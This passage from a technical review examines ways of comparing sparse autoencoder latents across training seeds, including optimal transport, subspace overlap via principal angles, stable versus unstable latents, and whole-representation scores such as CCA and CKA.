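Whether sensitivity to rotation is a fault depends on whether the axes matter. Khosla and Williams wanted a measure with this sensitivity, and tested theirs by gradually rotating the activations of one of two image classifiers trained from different seeds. The soft matching score fell as the rotation increased, so the networks' individual neurons must agree more than arbitrary axes would. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla,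 2025) offers a version that ignores rotations. It alternates between finding the best plan for the current rotation and the best rotation for the current plan. This could reduce the transport cost of ROTATION to zero, which would make it indistinguishable from two identical runs.

### How much of the cost is blur

Suvorikova and colleagues first tried their method on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model that writes children's stories. They trained five TopK SAEs on it with the same data and different seeds. Each SAE has 64 latents for 64 dimensions, which is unusually narrow.

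On stories about animals, the average energy-weighted cost without an entropy term was 0.69, which corresponds to an average activation cosine of 0.65. With equal weights, the cost was 0.86 and the cosine 0.57. High-energy latents therefore match better than the rest, much as frequent latents did under one-to-one matching. At $\varepsilon=0.30$, the main setting for this model, the energy-weighted cost was 1.03, about a third of which comes from the blur that the entropy term adds.

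At $\varepsilon=0.30$, the method also fails the most basic check, that a run should agree perfectly with itself. Comparing each SAE with itself gave a transport cost of about 0.38, and only 69% of the weight stayed with the same latent, compared with 99.8% at $\varepsilon=0.10$.

A value of $\varepsilon$ that works for one dictionary may not work for another. For larger models, with SAEs of 3,072 and 6,144 latents, Suvorikova and colleagues used $\varepsilon=0.10$ as their main setting. When they compared each SAE with itself at that setting, 77–81% of the weight stayed on the same latent for GPT-2 small and 73–76% for TinyStories-33M, but only 28–29% for Pythia-160M. Almost no weight can leak between latents that never fire together at $\varepsilon=0.10$, so the Pythia SAEs must contain many latents with similar activity. In these SAEs, 12 to 16 latents have about half of all the energy.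 Such high-energy latents often fire on punctuation and function words, so they probably cause much of the leak. If 30% of a Pythia latent's weight goes to one latent in another run, that is about as much as the latent would typically keep when its SAE is compared with itself.

It would help to report the transport cost of comparing a run with itself next to every cost between runs, as Suvorikova and colleagues do for TinyStories-1M. Subtracting this self-comparison cost is a rough correction, but it can change a conclusion. The five SAEs differed more on stories about family than on stories about animals at every $\varepsilon$ from 0.03 to 0.60. The subtraction hardly changed that gap up to $\varepsilon=0.30$, but removed about three quarters of it at 0.60.

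### Topics, family words and rare latents

The same SAEs disagreed more about families than about animals. Suvorikova and colleagues separated two causes by combining the weights from one topic with the costs from the other. At $\varepsilon=0.30$, about 64% of the difference came from the weights, because family stories shift energy towards latents that match less well. The other 36% came from the costs, because the latents fired together less. With equal weights, there was no clear difference between the topics.

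The topic effect did not carry over to the larger models. At $\varepsilon=0.10$, the difference ranged from −2.3% to +2.1% across models and widths, and with ten seeds per model at width 3,072, none of the three models showed a clear difference. For GPT-2 at that width, the costs raised disagreement on family stories and the weights lowered it by about as much, so a total that stays the same across topics can hide two real changes.

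The method is more informative about individual latents. One latent in the TinyStories-1M run with seed 104 fires most strongly on "mom", "my" and "dad", and so does one in the run with seed 101. On family stories at $\varepsilon=0.10$, 98.75% of the first latent's weight goes to the second, but this makes up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The second latent has about 1.8 times as much weight as the first, so the first could not have supplied more than about 55% of it. The second also looks broader, since words for family members account for 54% of its energy, compared with 81% for the first. A one-to-one match would pair these two latents without showing that nearly half of the second's weight has to come from elsewhere.

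Weak latents account for a disproportionate share of the disagreement. Suvorikova and colleagues ranked each SAE's latents by energy on neutral text and divided them into three groups. Across the larger models, the strongest group held about half of the energy and produced 16–29% of the transport cost, while the weakest held about 10% of the energy and produced 28–40%. Someone who reads only the strongest latents will therefore probably overestimate how well two runs agree.

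But a weak latent can have a high cost even when the other run contains its feature. Suppose two runs contain the same two features, and the matching latents always fire together and in proportion, but never with latents for the other feature. In run A they have 60% and 40% of the energy, and in run B they have 50% each. Then 10% of the weight has to go to the wrong partner at a cost of 2, so the total cost is 0.2 even though every latent has a perfect counterpart. In the larger models, between 2 and 16 latents have half of the energy, and small differences in their strength could move a lot of weight onto weak latents.

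Rare inputs are another source of error. Suvorikova and colleagues calculate 95% confidence intervals by resampling whole documents. They tested the intervals on artificial data in which one document in 200 had a large effect on the result. With samples of 64 documents, the intervals for three fractions and a cost all contained the true values only 27.5% of the time, because most samples included none of the influential documents. With 4,096 documents, this rose to 93.5%. The intervals also treat the trained SAEs as fixed, so they leave out uncertainty from the choice of seeds. In the five-seed TinyStories-1M comparison, that choice added about twice as much uncertainty to the topic difference as the choice of documents.

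### Features with no counterpart

Optimal transport must assign all of a feature's weight, which causes trouble when the other run lacks that feature. If we add an unrelated latent with 1% of the energy to run A in SPLIT, its weight has to go to the comma and full-stop latents, the only ones available. Its fractions add up to 100%, just like those of a latent with perfect partners, so only its cost of 2 shows that the match is poor. In a large dictionary, such latents can also use up capacity that other latents need to match with their true partners.

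Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, modify soft matching so that it moves only a chosen share $s$ of the total weight and leaves out the part that matches worst. In one simulation, they compared a reference set of 100 units with two candidates. The first contained all 100 reference signals plus 60 units of noise, and the second had 100 units, of which 80 matched the reference. Ordinary soft matching wrongly ranked the first candidate below the second, with scores of 0.34 and 0.42. Partial matching ranked them correctly, with scores of 0.72 and 0.65.

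They also tried it on two image classifiers trained from different seeds, and generated the image that activates each unit most strongly. In the examples they show, the images are nearly identical for pairs from the best-matched tenth of units and clearly different for pairs from the worst-matched tenth.

Partial matching doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, and it requires a choice of $s$. Kapoor and colleagues calculate the cost for many values of $s$ and pick the point where the curve bends most sharply. They warn that this fails if the curve is smooth, because the method then tends to pick a value near one end. The method might work for SAEs if most latents match either well or hardly at all, as the two clusters of cosines in EleutherAI's post suggest. If many latents fall in between, any choice of $s$ would be as debatable as a cutoff of 0.7. Kapoor and colleagues tested the method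 on image models and brain scans, not on SAEs.

Another option is to let the row and column totals miss their targets, with a penalty for doing so. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that such an unbalanced plan also changes only a little when the costs change a little, but all their experiments use the balanced one. For now, the simplest safeguard is to report the share of a latent's weight that goes to partners below a cutoff cost, which they also define. The unrelated latent would score 0 at any cutoff below 2. The punctuation latent would score 0 at a cutoff of 0.5 but 1 at 0.6, so the result again depends on the choice of cutoff.

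### Fractions and meaning

A large fraction at a low cost does not establish that two latents mean the same thing. With activation costs, it shows only that they fire together on the chosen text, and their directions and effects on the output could still differ. Suvorikova and colleagues give the same caution about their own fractions. Li recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test on the network's output as well as how many have a high decoder cosine.

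In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) try to get closer to meaning by using transport to measure the distance between latents rather than to match them. They collect the tokens on which a latent fires most strongly and represent the latent by the network's activation vectors on those tokens, weighted by how strongly it fires. The distance between two latents is the optimal transport distance between their weighted sets of vectors. Ordinary nearest-neighbour matching then assigns each latent its closest counterpart.

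They built this to match latents across layers of one network, not across seeds. Decoder directions at distant layers are hard to compare, so they look up the vectors for both latents' tokens at the same layer. They report more accurate matches than methods based on decoder directions or on a language model's judgement. For two seeds at one layer, the vectors would already be in the same space. The latents would only need to fire on similar tokens, not the same ones, which would help if two runs had learned slightly different versions of one feature. But the method could also bring SPLIT's comma and full-stop latents close together, even though they never fire on the same token, because the network represents the two marks similarly.

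## Rotated features and shared subspaces

The two runs in ROTATION span exactly the same four dimensions, but one-to-one matching finds no shared latents and optimal transport gives a high transport cost. Such cases matter because some real features don't have a direction of their own, so training has no reason to find the same directions in every run.

### Features without preferred axes

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-dimensional feature as one that has several coordinates and is irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation, possibly with a shift, splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. COMPOSITION is reducible, because colour and shape are independent and no shape is both red and blue. A circle is irreducible, because fixing the first coordinate of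 a point $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ leaves at most two possible values for the second, however the axes are rotated.

Engels and colleagues found such circles by grouping the latents of SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In both models, the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, and so do the months. To test whether models use the circle, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced the two circle coordinates at "Monday" with those of another day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

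If the model uses a plane but no particular direction in it, two runs could describe the plane with differently rotated latents and both be right. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for manifolds in general, meaning curved, low-dimensional shapes such as rings. An SAE can represent a manifold with a few latents that fire together and whose span contains the whole shape, or it can tile the manifold, giving each latent its own patch. Many bases and many tilings fit the same shape, so different seeds can produce different, equally valid sets of latents. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found SAEs that mix the two strategies. Among the latents that represent calendar years, some follow the last digit, firing once every ten years, while others represent the decade. The paper's main experiments examine how individual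 SAEs represent manifolds, so the explanation of seed differences is an inference from geometry.

How freely the axes can rotate depends on how many latents a run uses for the feature. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. As with the ring of months, three latents 120 degrees apart are enough, at any orientation. The total activation per day averages between 1.64 and 1.66 across orientations, so an L1 penalty is nearly the same for all of them. With seven latents, the penalty is lowest when each day has its own latent, for a total activation of 1 per day.

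There may therefore be a good reason for a wide SAE to find the same seven directions every time, especially if the model itself treats the days as separate states. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) presents evidence that it does. Gupta and colleagues moved the early-layer activation of a weekday token around the ring in Llama-3.1-8B, and the later layers responded in steps, changing little near each day and quickly in between. Engels and colleagues had seen phrases like "very late on Monday" shift the representation towards Tuesday, which suggested that the ring encodes continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shift it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day moved the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A continuous feature such as colour or temperature is probably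 a better example of a feature without preferred axes than the weekday ring, which is the standard one.

Rotated latents on a ring can also often pass a cosine cutoff, because a ring spans only two dimensions. If two runs each use three evenly spaced latents at a random orientation, every latent is within 60 degrees of a partner in the other run, and all three pairs pass a cutoff of 0.7 about 76% of the time. Rotation disrupts matching more in higher dimensions, as in ROTATION, where no cosine exceeds 0.5.

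### Principal angles and overlap

Principal angles, which Camille Jordan introduced in 1875, compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. *Subspace Recovery from Heterogeneous Data with Non-isotropic Noise* (2022) points out that these angles do not depend on the basis used for either subspace, so they are the same whichever latents span it.

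To compute them, take a group of latents from each run and find an orthonormal basis for the span of its decoder directions, meaning a set of unit vectors at right angles that spans the same subspace. Put the two bases into the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. The singular values of $Q_A^\top Q_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles. If both subspaces have dimension $r$, the overlap score averages the squared cosines:

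$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac1r\,\bigl\|Q_A^\top Q_B\bigr\|_F^2=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i .$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries, so the score can be computed without finding the angles. The score is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025) compared several such measures for subspaces of a network's parameters in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*. They preferred overlap because it is easy to interpret and, unlike some of the others, does not take nearly the same value for almost any pair of subspaces in high dimensions.

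In ROTATION, both groups of directions are already orthonormal, so $Q_A^\top Q_B$ is the table of their 16 cosines. Each cosine is 0.5 or −0.5, so each square is 0.25. The squares sum to 4, and dividing by the dimension, which is also 4, gives an overlap of 1. All four principal angles are therefore zero.

COMPOSITION takes more care, because the subspaces have different dimensions. Run A's six directions span six dimensions. Run B has nine directions, each with equal amounts of one colour and one shape. Any weighted sum of them has colour coefficients and shape coefficients with the same total, so they span only five dimensions. The direction they miss is

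$$m=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}\,(d_{\text{red}}+d_{\text{green}}+d_{\text{blue}}-d_{\text{circle}}-d_{\text{square}}-d_{\text{triangle}}).$$

Every input has exactly one colour and one shape, each with strength 1, so its component along the missing direction $m$ is $(1-1)/\sqrt6=0$. Run B therefore loses nothing by leaving $m$ out.

For subspaces of unequal dimension, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) divides by the smaller one, so a score of 1 means that the larger subspace contains the smaller. Dividing by the larger dimension penalizes whatever the smaller subspace lacks. The four cases give:

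| Case | Dimensions spanned by A and B | Overlap, divided by the smaller | Overlap, divided by the larger |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SPLIT | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| COMPOSITION | 6 and 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| ABSORPTION | 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ROTATION | 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |

### Equal spans and unequal activations

Subspace comparison solves ROTATION by discarding information needed for the other cases. In ABSORPTION, the subspaces overlap perfectly even though run B's "starts with L" latent does not fire on "lion". The comparison misses this difference because decoder directions show which subspace a run can write to, but not when it writes there.

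They also ignore signs, which matter when activations cannot be negative. Suppose both runs in ROTATION were ReLU SAEs and the input was $e_2$. Run A would reconstruct it exactly with one latent. Run B's best reconstruction would be $\tfrac12(f_1+f_3)$, which captures half of the squared length. The same holds for $e_3$ and $e_4$. Two SAEs with an overlap of 1 can therefore differ greatly in what they reconstruct.

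One remedy is to compare the spans of activations instead of individual directions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, developed a theory of this for the neurons of separately trained networks, and it applies equally well to latents. The theory represents each unit as a vector of its activations on a fixed set of inputs. A group of units $X$ in one network and a group $Y$ in the other match exactly if their vectors span the same subspace. The next layer takes weighted sums of activations, so it could get the same information from either group. The groups match approximately if each vector's distance to the span of the other group's vectors is at most $\varepsilon$ times that vector's norm.

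The union of two matches is also a match, so there is always one largest match, called the maximum match. The procedure for finding it starts with every unit in both networks and repeatedly deletes any unit whose list is too far from the span of the other network's remaining units, until no such units are left. The maximum match measures overall agreement but does not show which units belong together. To identify those groups, Wang and colleagues define a simple match as one that is not a union of smaller matches, and they prove that every match is a union of simple ones. The networks agree unit by unit if the simple matches are mostly pairs, but only as whole groups if the simple matches are large.

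Exact matching distinguishes two of the small cases, ROTATION and ABSORPTION, that overlap cannot. In ROTATION, if signed activations are allowed and run A's four latents vary independently, the only simple match contains all eight latents, because each latent in one run needs all four in the other. ABSORPTION has two simple matches. One contains the two "lion" latents, because their activations are proportional. The other contains all four latents, because run A's "starts with L" activation is a sum of run B's "starts with L" and "lion" activations. A latent that can be matched only together with a more specific latent is a useful clue to absorption.

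The theory does poorly on SPLIT and COMPOSITION. In SPLIT, neither the comma latent's list nor the full-stop latent's is a multiple of the punctuation latent's, so the procedure deletes both. That leaves the punctuation latent with nothing to match, so the maximum match is empty. In COMPOSITION, the procedure deletes run B's nine latents first, then run A's six. Keeping every latent would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.71 in SPLIT and 0.67 in COMPOSITION. At 0.71, a unit counts as matched even if half of its energy is unexplained.

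Wang and colleagues applied their method to image classifiers trained from different seeds. In most convolutional layers the maximum match contained very few neurons, and in deep networks it was close to empty. Layers near the input and output matched better, but even these had few small simple matches. They did not determine whether the networks had learned different things or subspace match was a poor measure.

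*Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (Johnson, 2019) argues that the measure is at fault because layers without a subspace match can still span isomorphic subspaces. But any two subspaces of equal dimension are isomorphic, so by that standard a latent for commas would match a latent for Korean text. A better reason to doubt the measure is that deleting a unit without a match can lead to the deletion of others that depended on it, as in SPLIT. The maximum match can therefore be small even when one network contains everything in the other.

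### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the largest test of whether real SAEs rotate their features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. They trained each on the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For each latent in one run, they measured the fraction of the other 95 runs that contained a match at their nearest-neighbour cutoff of 0.7. This fraction estimates the probability that the latent reappears in another run, and it averaged about 0.75.

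Most latents reappear in nearly all of the other runs or in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. By this definition, 52% were stable and 9.8% unstable. Elsewhere in the paper, the shares for what appears to be the same setting are 45% and 8.0%, so these figures are best treated as approximate.

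Removing stable latents did much more damage than removing unstable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for stable latents firing more often (on 0.44% of tokens on average, against 0.18%). The damage was averaged over all tokens, so a latent that fires on one token in 500 could matter a great deal on those tokens and barely affect the average.

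Stable and unstable latents also differ in content. Among latents with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appears in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Unstable latents tend to respond to fragments such as "Tor" at the start of a word, and stable ones to constructions such as "so as to". GPT-5 classified 100 latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their explanations alone.

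Several changes to the set-up altered the unstable share, and none removed it entirely. This table compares designs on the same layer at the same width:

| SAE design | Average active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
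| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several values of $k$, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned firing threshold. These results agree with Paulo and Belrose, rather than Song and colleagues, on the stability of L1 SAEs. L1 SAEs are more stable but reconstruct less accurately. Greater stability does not always require worse reconstruction, since JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction in the table with a third as many unstable latents, though it uses somewhat more active latents.

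As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off near 8%. It ranged across models from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma-2-2B to 47% in a wide SAE on a middle layer of Pythia-160M.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of cosine cutoffs, few latents were stable. Automatic explanations could still score well on these SAEs, so a convincing explanation is no evidence that a latent will reappear. The control supports reappearance as a test of individual latents, but it doesn't test whether the unstable ones share a subspace.

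Stable latents from many runs can also be combined. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but during this training some directions drifted towards ones that recur less often. Some unstable directions therefore seem to be useful, which counts against dismissing them as noise.

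### Do unstable latents share a subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different choices of axes within a shared region. They first measured how many dimensions the unstable latents fill. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of a matrix of decoder directions and $p_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, the effective rank is

$$\text{ER}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Bigr).$$

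Directions that fill $r$ dimensions evenly have an effective rank of $r$. With equal numbers of latents in each set, the unstable sets had an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500, or 0.59 to 0.65 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The stable sets had an effective rank of roughly 620, or about 0.80 of the dimensions.

They then tested whether different runs share the subspace. They took the $r$ directions that best summarize one run's unstable latents and measured how much of the squared length of another run's unstable latents lies in their span. These directions captured nearly as much as the second run's own best $r$ directions.

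The trouble is that large subspaces overlap heavily by chance. Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the matrices that project onto two $r$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space. The overlap is $\tfrac1r\operatorname{tr}(P_AP_B)$. If the second subspace is random, no direction is special, so on average $P_B$ keeps a fraction $r/d$ of the squared length of any vector. Therefore

$$\mathbb E[\text{overlap}]=\frac1r\operatorname{tr}\Bigl(P_A\cdot\frac rd\,I\Bigr)=\frac rd .$$

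Fernandez and colleagues confirm this in simulations, where the score hardly varies from one random pair to the next. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (Aubrun, 2021) shows that when two random subspaces each have half the dimensions of a large space, their principal angles spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees, so the average squared cosine is one half.

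For the four dimensions of ROTATION in GPT-2's 768, chance is 0.5%, and an overlap of 1 would be overwhelming evidence. For 500 dimensions, chance is 65%. Two subspaces that large must even have at least $2\times500-768=232$ dimensions exactly in common. The same $r/d$ applies to the transfer test, since a random 500-dimensional subspace captures 65% of the other run's unstable latents on average. One way to correct for this is to rescale the score so that chance becomes 0:

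$$\frac{\text{overlap}-r/d}{1-r/d}.$$

At 500 dimensions, an overlap of 0.80 would become 0.43.

The paper's appendix does not answer this objection for GPT-2. It compares subspace similarity with a random baseline only in a synthetic model, while the GPT-2 curves show transfer within and between runs without a chance level. The curves are still informative because the unstable latents do not fill the space evenly. Their leading directions should capture more than $r/d$ of their own run, so a between-run score close to the within-run score would also be above chance. However, the curves don't show how far above chance it would be, which readers need to know.

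Even a baseline of $r/d$ may be too low, because a network's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and any two groups of latents may favour the same ones. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, faced this problem with recordings from monkeys preparing and then making a reach. They measured how much of the activity during preparation lay in the ten leading dimensions of the activity during movement. For their baseline, they drew random sets of dimensions according to the recordings' overall covariance instead of treating all directions alike. For SAEs, a similar control would test how well one run's stable latents capture the other run's unstable ones, using the same number of dimensions. If the stable latents did as well as the first run's unstable ones, the transfer would show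 only that both runs describe the same network.

The objection applies only partly to a separate result from Gerasimov and colleagues. They trained a linear classifier to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run, then applied it to another. It did almost as well on the second run, with an F1 of 0.67 to 0.73 depending on the definition of unstable. If a tenth of latents are unstable, labeling every latent unstable would score only about 0.18. Unstable latents therefore point towards a common region in different runs. But a linear classifier can work if they lie on one side of a boundary, which is a much weaker condition than spanning the same subspace.

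Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic model to show that rotation is enough to produce unstable latents. The model had 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had their own directions, and 20 lay in a shared plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The subspaces that different runs learned for these 20 were still more similar than random ones.

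Rotation within a plane cannot by itself explain a figure as low as 0.25, at least with the paper's usual cutoff of 0.7. Every direction in a plane is within 45 degrees of one of four directions spaced 90 degrees apart, so a run with latents in those four directions would contain a match for any latent in the plane. Even 20 random latents in the plane would all fail to match a given direction only about 0.3% of the time. Either the runs used very few latents for the plane, or many of the latents point partly out of it, perhaps because they mix in pieces of other features. In the model, features crowded into a small subspace do become unstable, but the runs seem to differ by more than a choice of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not prove that every unstable latent in a real SAE arises this way.

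### Choosing the group

A subspace score also depends on which latents go into the group. The unstable group in GPT-2 has about 1,600 latents, which respond to word fragments, names, punctuation and other things. Even a perfect overlap between two such groups would not show which latents in one run correspond to a given latent in the other.

Engels and colleagues formed smaller groups by linking latents with similar decoder directions. This method works for a tiled feature if neighbouring tiles point in similar directions. It fails for ROTATION, where the four latents within each run are at right angles to each other and would form four separate groups. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents for colours, days and temperature. Decoder cosine did not separate the three features, but two measures based on which latents fire together did.

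One of these was an Ising model, a model from physics that estimates how much one latent's firing raises or lowers the chance that another fires, given the activity of all the others. Latents that jointly span a feature tend to fire together, and latents that tile one tend to exclude each other, so a strong link of either sign suggests a common feature. The comparison used only three latents per feature, which is enough to show that decoder cosine can fail but not that the alternative is reliable across a whole dictionary.

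Researchers can also build groups into the training. Dalili and Mahdavi, who proved that multi-dimensional features can force splits, propose an SAE that switches whole groups of directions on and off. On Mistral-7B, one group contained the complete ring of months in calendar order. Researchers could match such groups between runs by how much their subspaces overlap, and rotation inside a group would not affect the match. In comparisons on GPT-2 with a matched budget, the grouped SAE's reconstruction was less accurate.

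Researchers should choose the group of latents in each run without looking at the other run, whatever method they use. Otherwise, they could keep adding latents until the overlap looks good. This will always work eventually, because two groups that both span all 768 dimensions have an overlap of 1 regardless of what their latents represent.

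## Similarity scores for whole representations

Subspace overlap requires choosing a group of latents from each run. An older family of scores compares whole representations instead. Researchers use these scores to compare layers of neural networks, or networks with brains. The scores work on any two tables whose rows refer to the same inputs. Let $X$ be the table for one representation, with one row per input and one column per unit (a neuron, a coordinate of the activation vector or a latent). Let $Y$ be the table for the other representation, which covers the same inputs but may have a different number of columns. Each column in both tables has its mean subtracted.

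### Four scores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, finds a weighted sum of $X$'s columns and a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds the next most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. These correlations are the cosines of principal angles, computed from lists of activations instead of decoder directions. The score is usually their average. A direction with a millionth of the variance counts as much as the main one, so singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) drops the directions with the least variance before applying CCA.

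Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It tabulates the distance between each pair of inputs in each representation, then correlates the two tables, usually by rank. The score is high if the same inputs lie close together in both representations.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does something similar with dot products. Its linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

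The numerator equals $\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j)$, where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the rows for input $i$. CKA is therefore the cosine between two tables of dot products, and it runs from 0 to 1.

Procrustes distance measures what remains after the best possible rotation:

$$\min_{Q}\|X-YQ\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|Y^\top X\|_* ,$$

where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The distance is the square root of this minimum. If $X$ and $Y$ differ in width, extra columns of zeros make up the difference.

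This table shows which changes to one representation leave each score the same, with one-to-one matching for comparison:

| Score | Reordering units | Rotation | Multiplying everything by one constant | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | same | same | same | same |
| SVCCA | same | same | same | same only if it drops no directions |
| Linear CKA | same | same | same | changes |
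| RSA, Euclidean distances and ranks | same | same | same | changes |
| Procrustes distance | same | same | same only if both tables are first scaled to equal size | changes |
| One-to-one matching by activation cosine | same | changes | same | changes |

RSA and CKA use only distances and dot products between the representations of inputs, which rotations and other orthogonal maps preserve. Reordering the latents is also an orthogonal map, so any score that orthogonal maps leave unchanged doesn't depend on the order of the latents. Such scores are convenient for comparing SAEs, but they can't show which latents correspond.

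### The four cases again

Here are the scores for the four small cases, assuming that punctuation and L-words are rare in the text, and that CCA averages over the smaller number of dimensions:

| Case | CCA on latent activations | CKA on latent activations | CKA on reconstructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SPLIT | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| COMPOSITION | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| ABSORPTION | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| ROTATION | 1 | 1 | 1 |

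ROTATION gets a perfect score everywhere, although no latent in either run has a counterpart in the other. ABSORPTION gets a lower CKA on latent activations, although one-to-one matching finds a partner for every latent. SPLIT and COMPOSITION have the same CKA for different reasons. RSA gives no score on the latents of COMPOSITION because run B puts all nine combinations at the same distance from each other, and correlation is undefined when one set of values is constant.

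Like regression, CCA overfits when there are more latents than tokens. With 16,384 latents and 10,000 tokens, any two runs typically get a perfect score.

The reconstruction column is the least informative. Both SAEs are trained to copy the same activation vectors, so their outputs will be similar if training worked. Suppose each SAE leaves 11% of the variance unexplained, about as much as the main TopK SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues. If the two errors are unrelated, the reconstructions differ by 22% of the variance, regardless of which directions the dictionaries contain. In COMPOSITION, the reconstructions are identical even though the two dictionaries share no directions.

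### How a few directions can dominate CKA

CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance. Take two representations with 100 directions each. One direction has variance 100 and is the same in both. The other 99 have variance 1 each and are unrelated, so about half of the total variance has no counterpart. With enough inputs,

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{100^2+99}\approx0.99 .$$

Average CCA for the same pair is 0.01, because only one direction in 100 agrees. If both tables are scaled to size one, the squared Procrustes distance is $2(1-s)$, where $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. Here $s=100/199\approx0.50$, which falls between the CCA of 0.01 and the CKA of 0.99. All three scores can therefore describe the same pair correctly.

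The energy of SAE latents can be about this uneven. In Suvorikova and colleagues' Pythia-160M runs, 12 to 16 latents have half of the energy. If the latents were uncorrelated and their energy equaled their variance, two such runs could share only those 12 to 16 latents and still have a CKA above 0.99.

A single input can dominate in the same way. Some language models give the first token of a text a vector many times longer than any other. If both networks do this, that vector's dot product with itself can outweigh the rest of each table, and CKA approaches 1 even if the networks represent other tokens differently.

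The score also rises when there are few inputs. Two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with $n$ rows (one per input) and $d$ columns, have a CKA of about $d/(n+d)$. With 512 columns, that is 0.5 for 512 inputs and 0.01 for about 50,000. A debiased version of the formula removes most of this effect, but large directions still dominate the score.

### Networks with different coordinates

Scores that ignore rotation are more useful for comparing separately trained networks. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to one running vector, the residual stream. In many designs, rotating that vector and adjusting all the weights that read from it or write to it would leave the network's outputs exactly the same. Separate training runs are therefore unlikely to end up with the same coordinates.

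If two SAEs have unrelated coordinates, the best match for a decoder direction among 4,096 others in 512 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.16, even if both SAEs learned exactly the same features. Researchers can pair the latents by their activity, which doesn't require shared coordinates, or align the coordinates first.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether latents that fire together across two networks also have similarly arranged decoder directions. In most comparisons, they ran both networks on 22,500 to 30,000 tokens of web text. They paired each latent of one SAE with the latent of the other whose activations correlated with it most. Then they put each SAE's decoder directions into a table, with paired latents in matching rows, and compared the two tables using SVCCA and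 RSA. Because the rows are latents rather than inputs, the scores depend on getting the pairs right.

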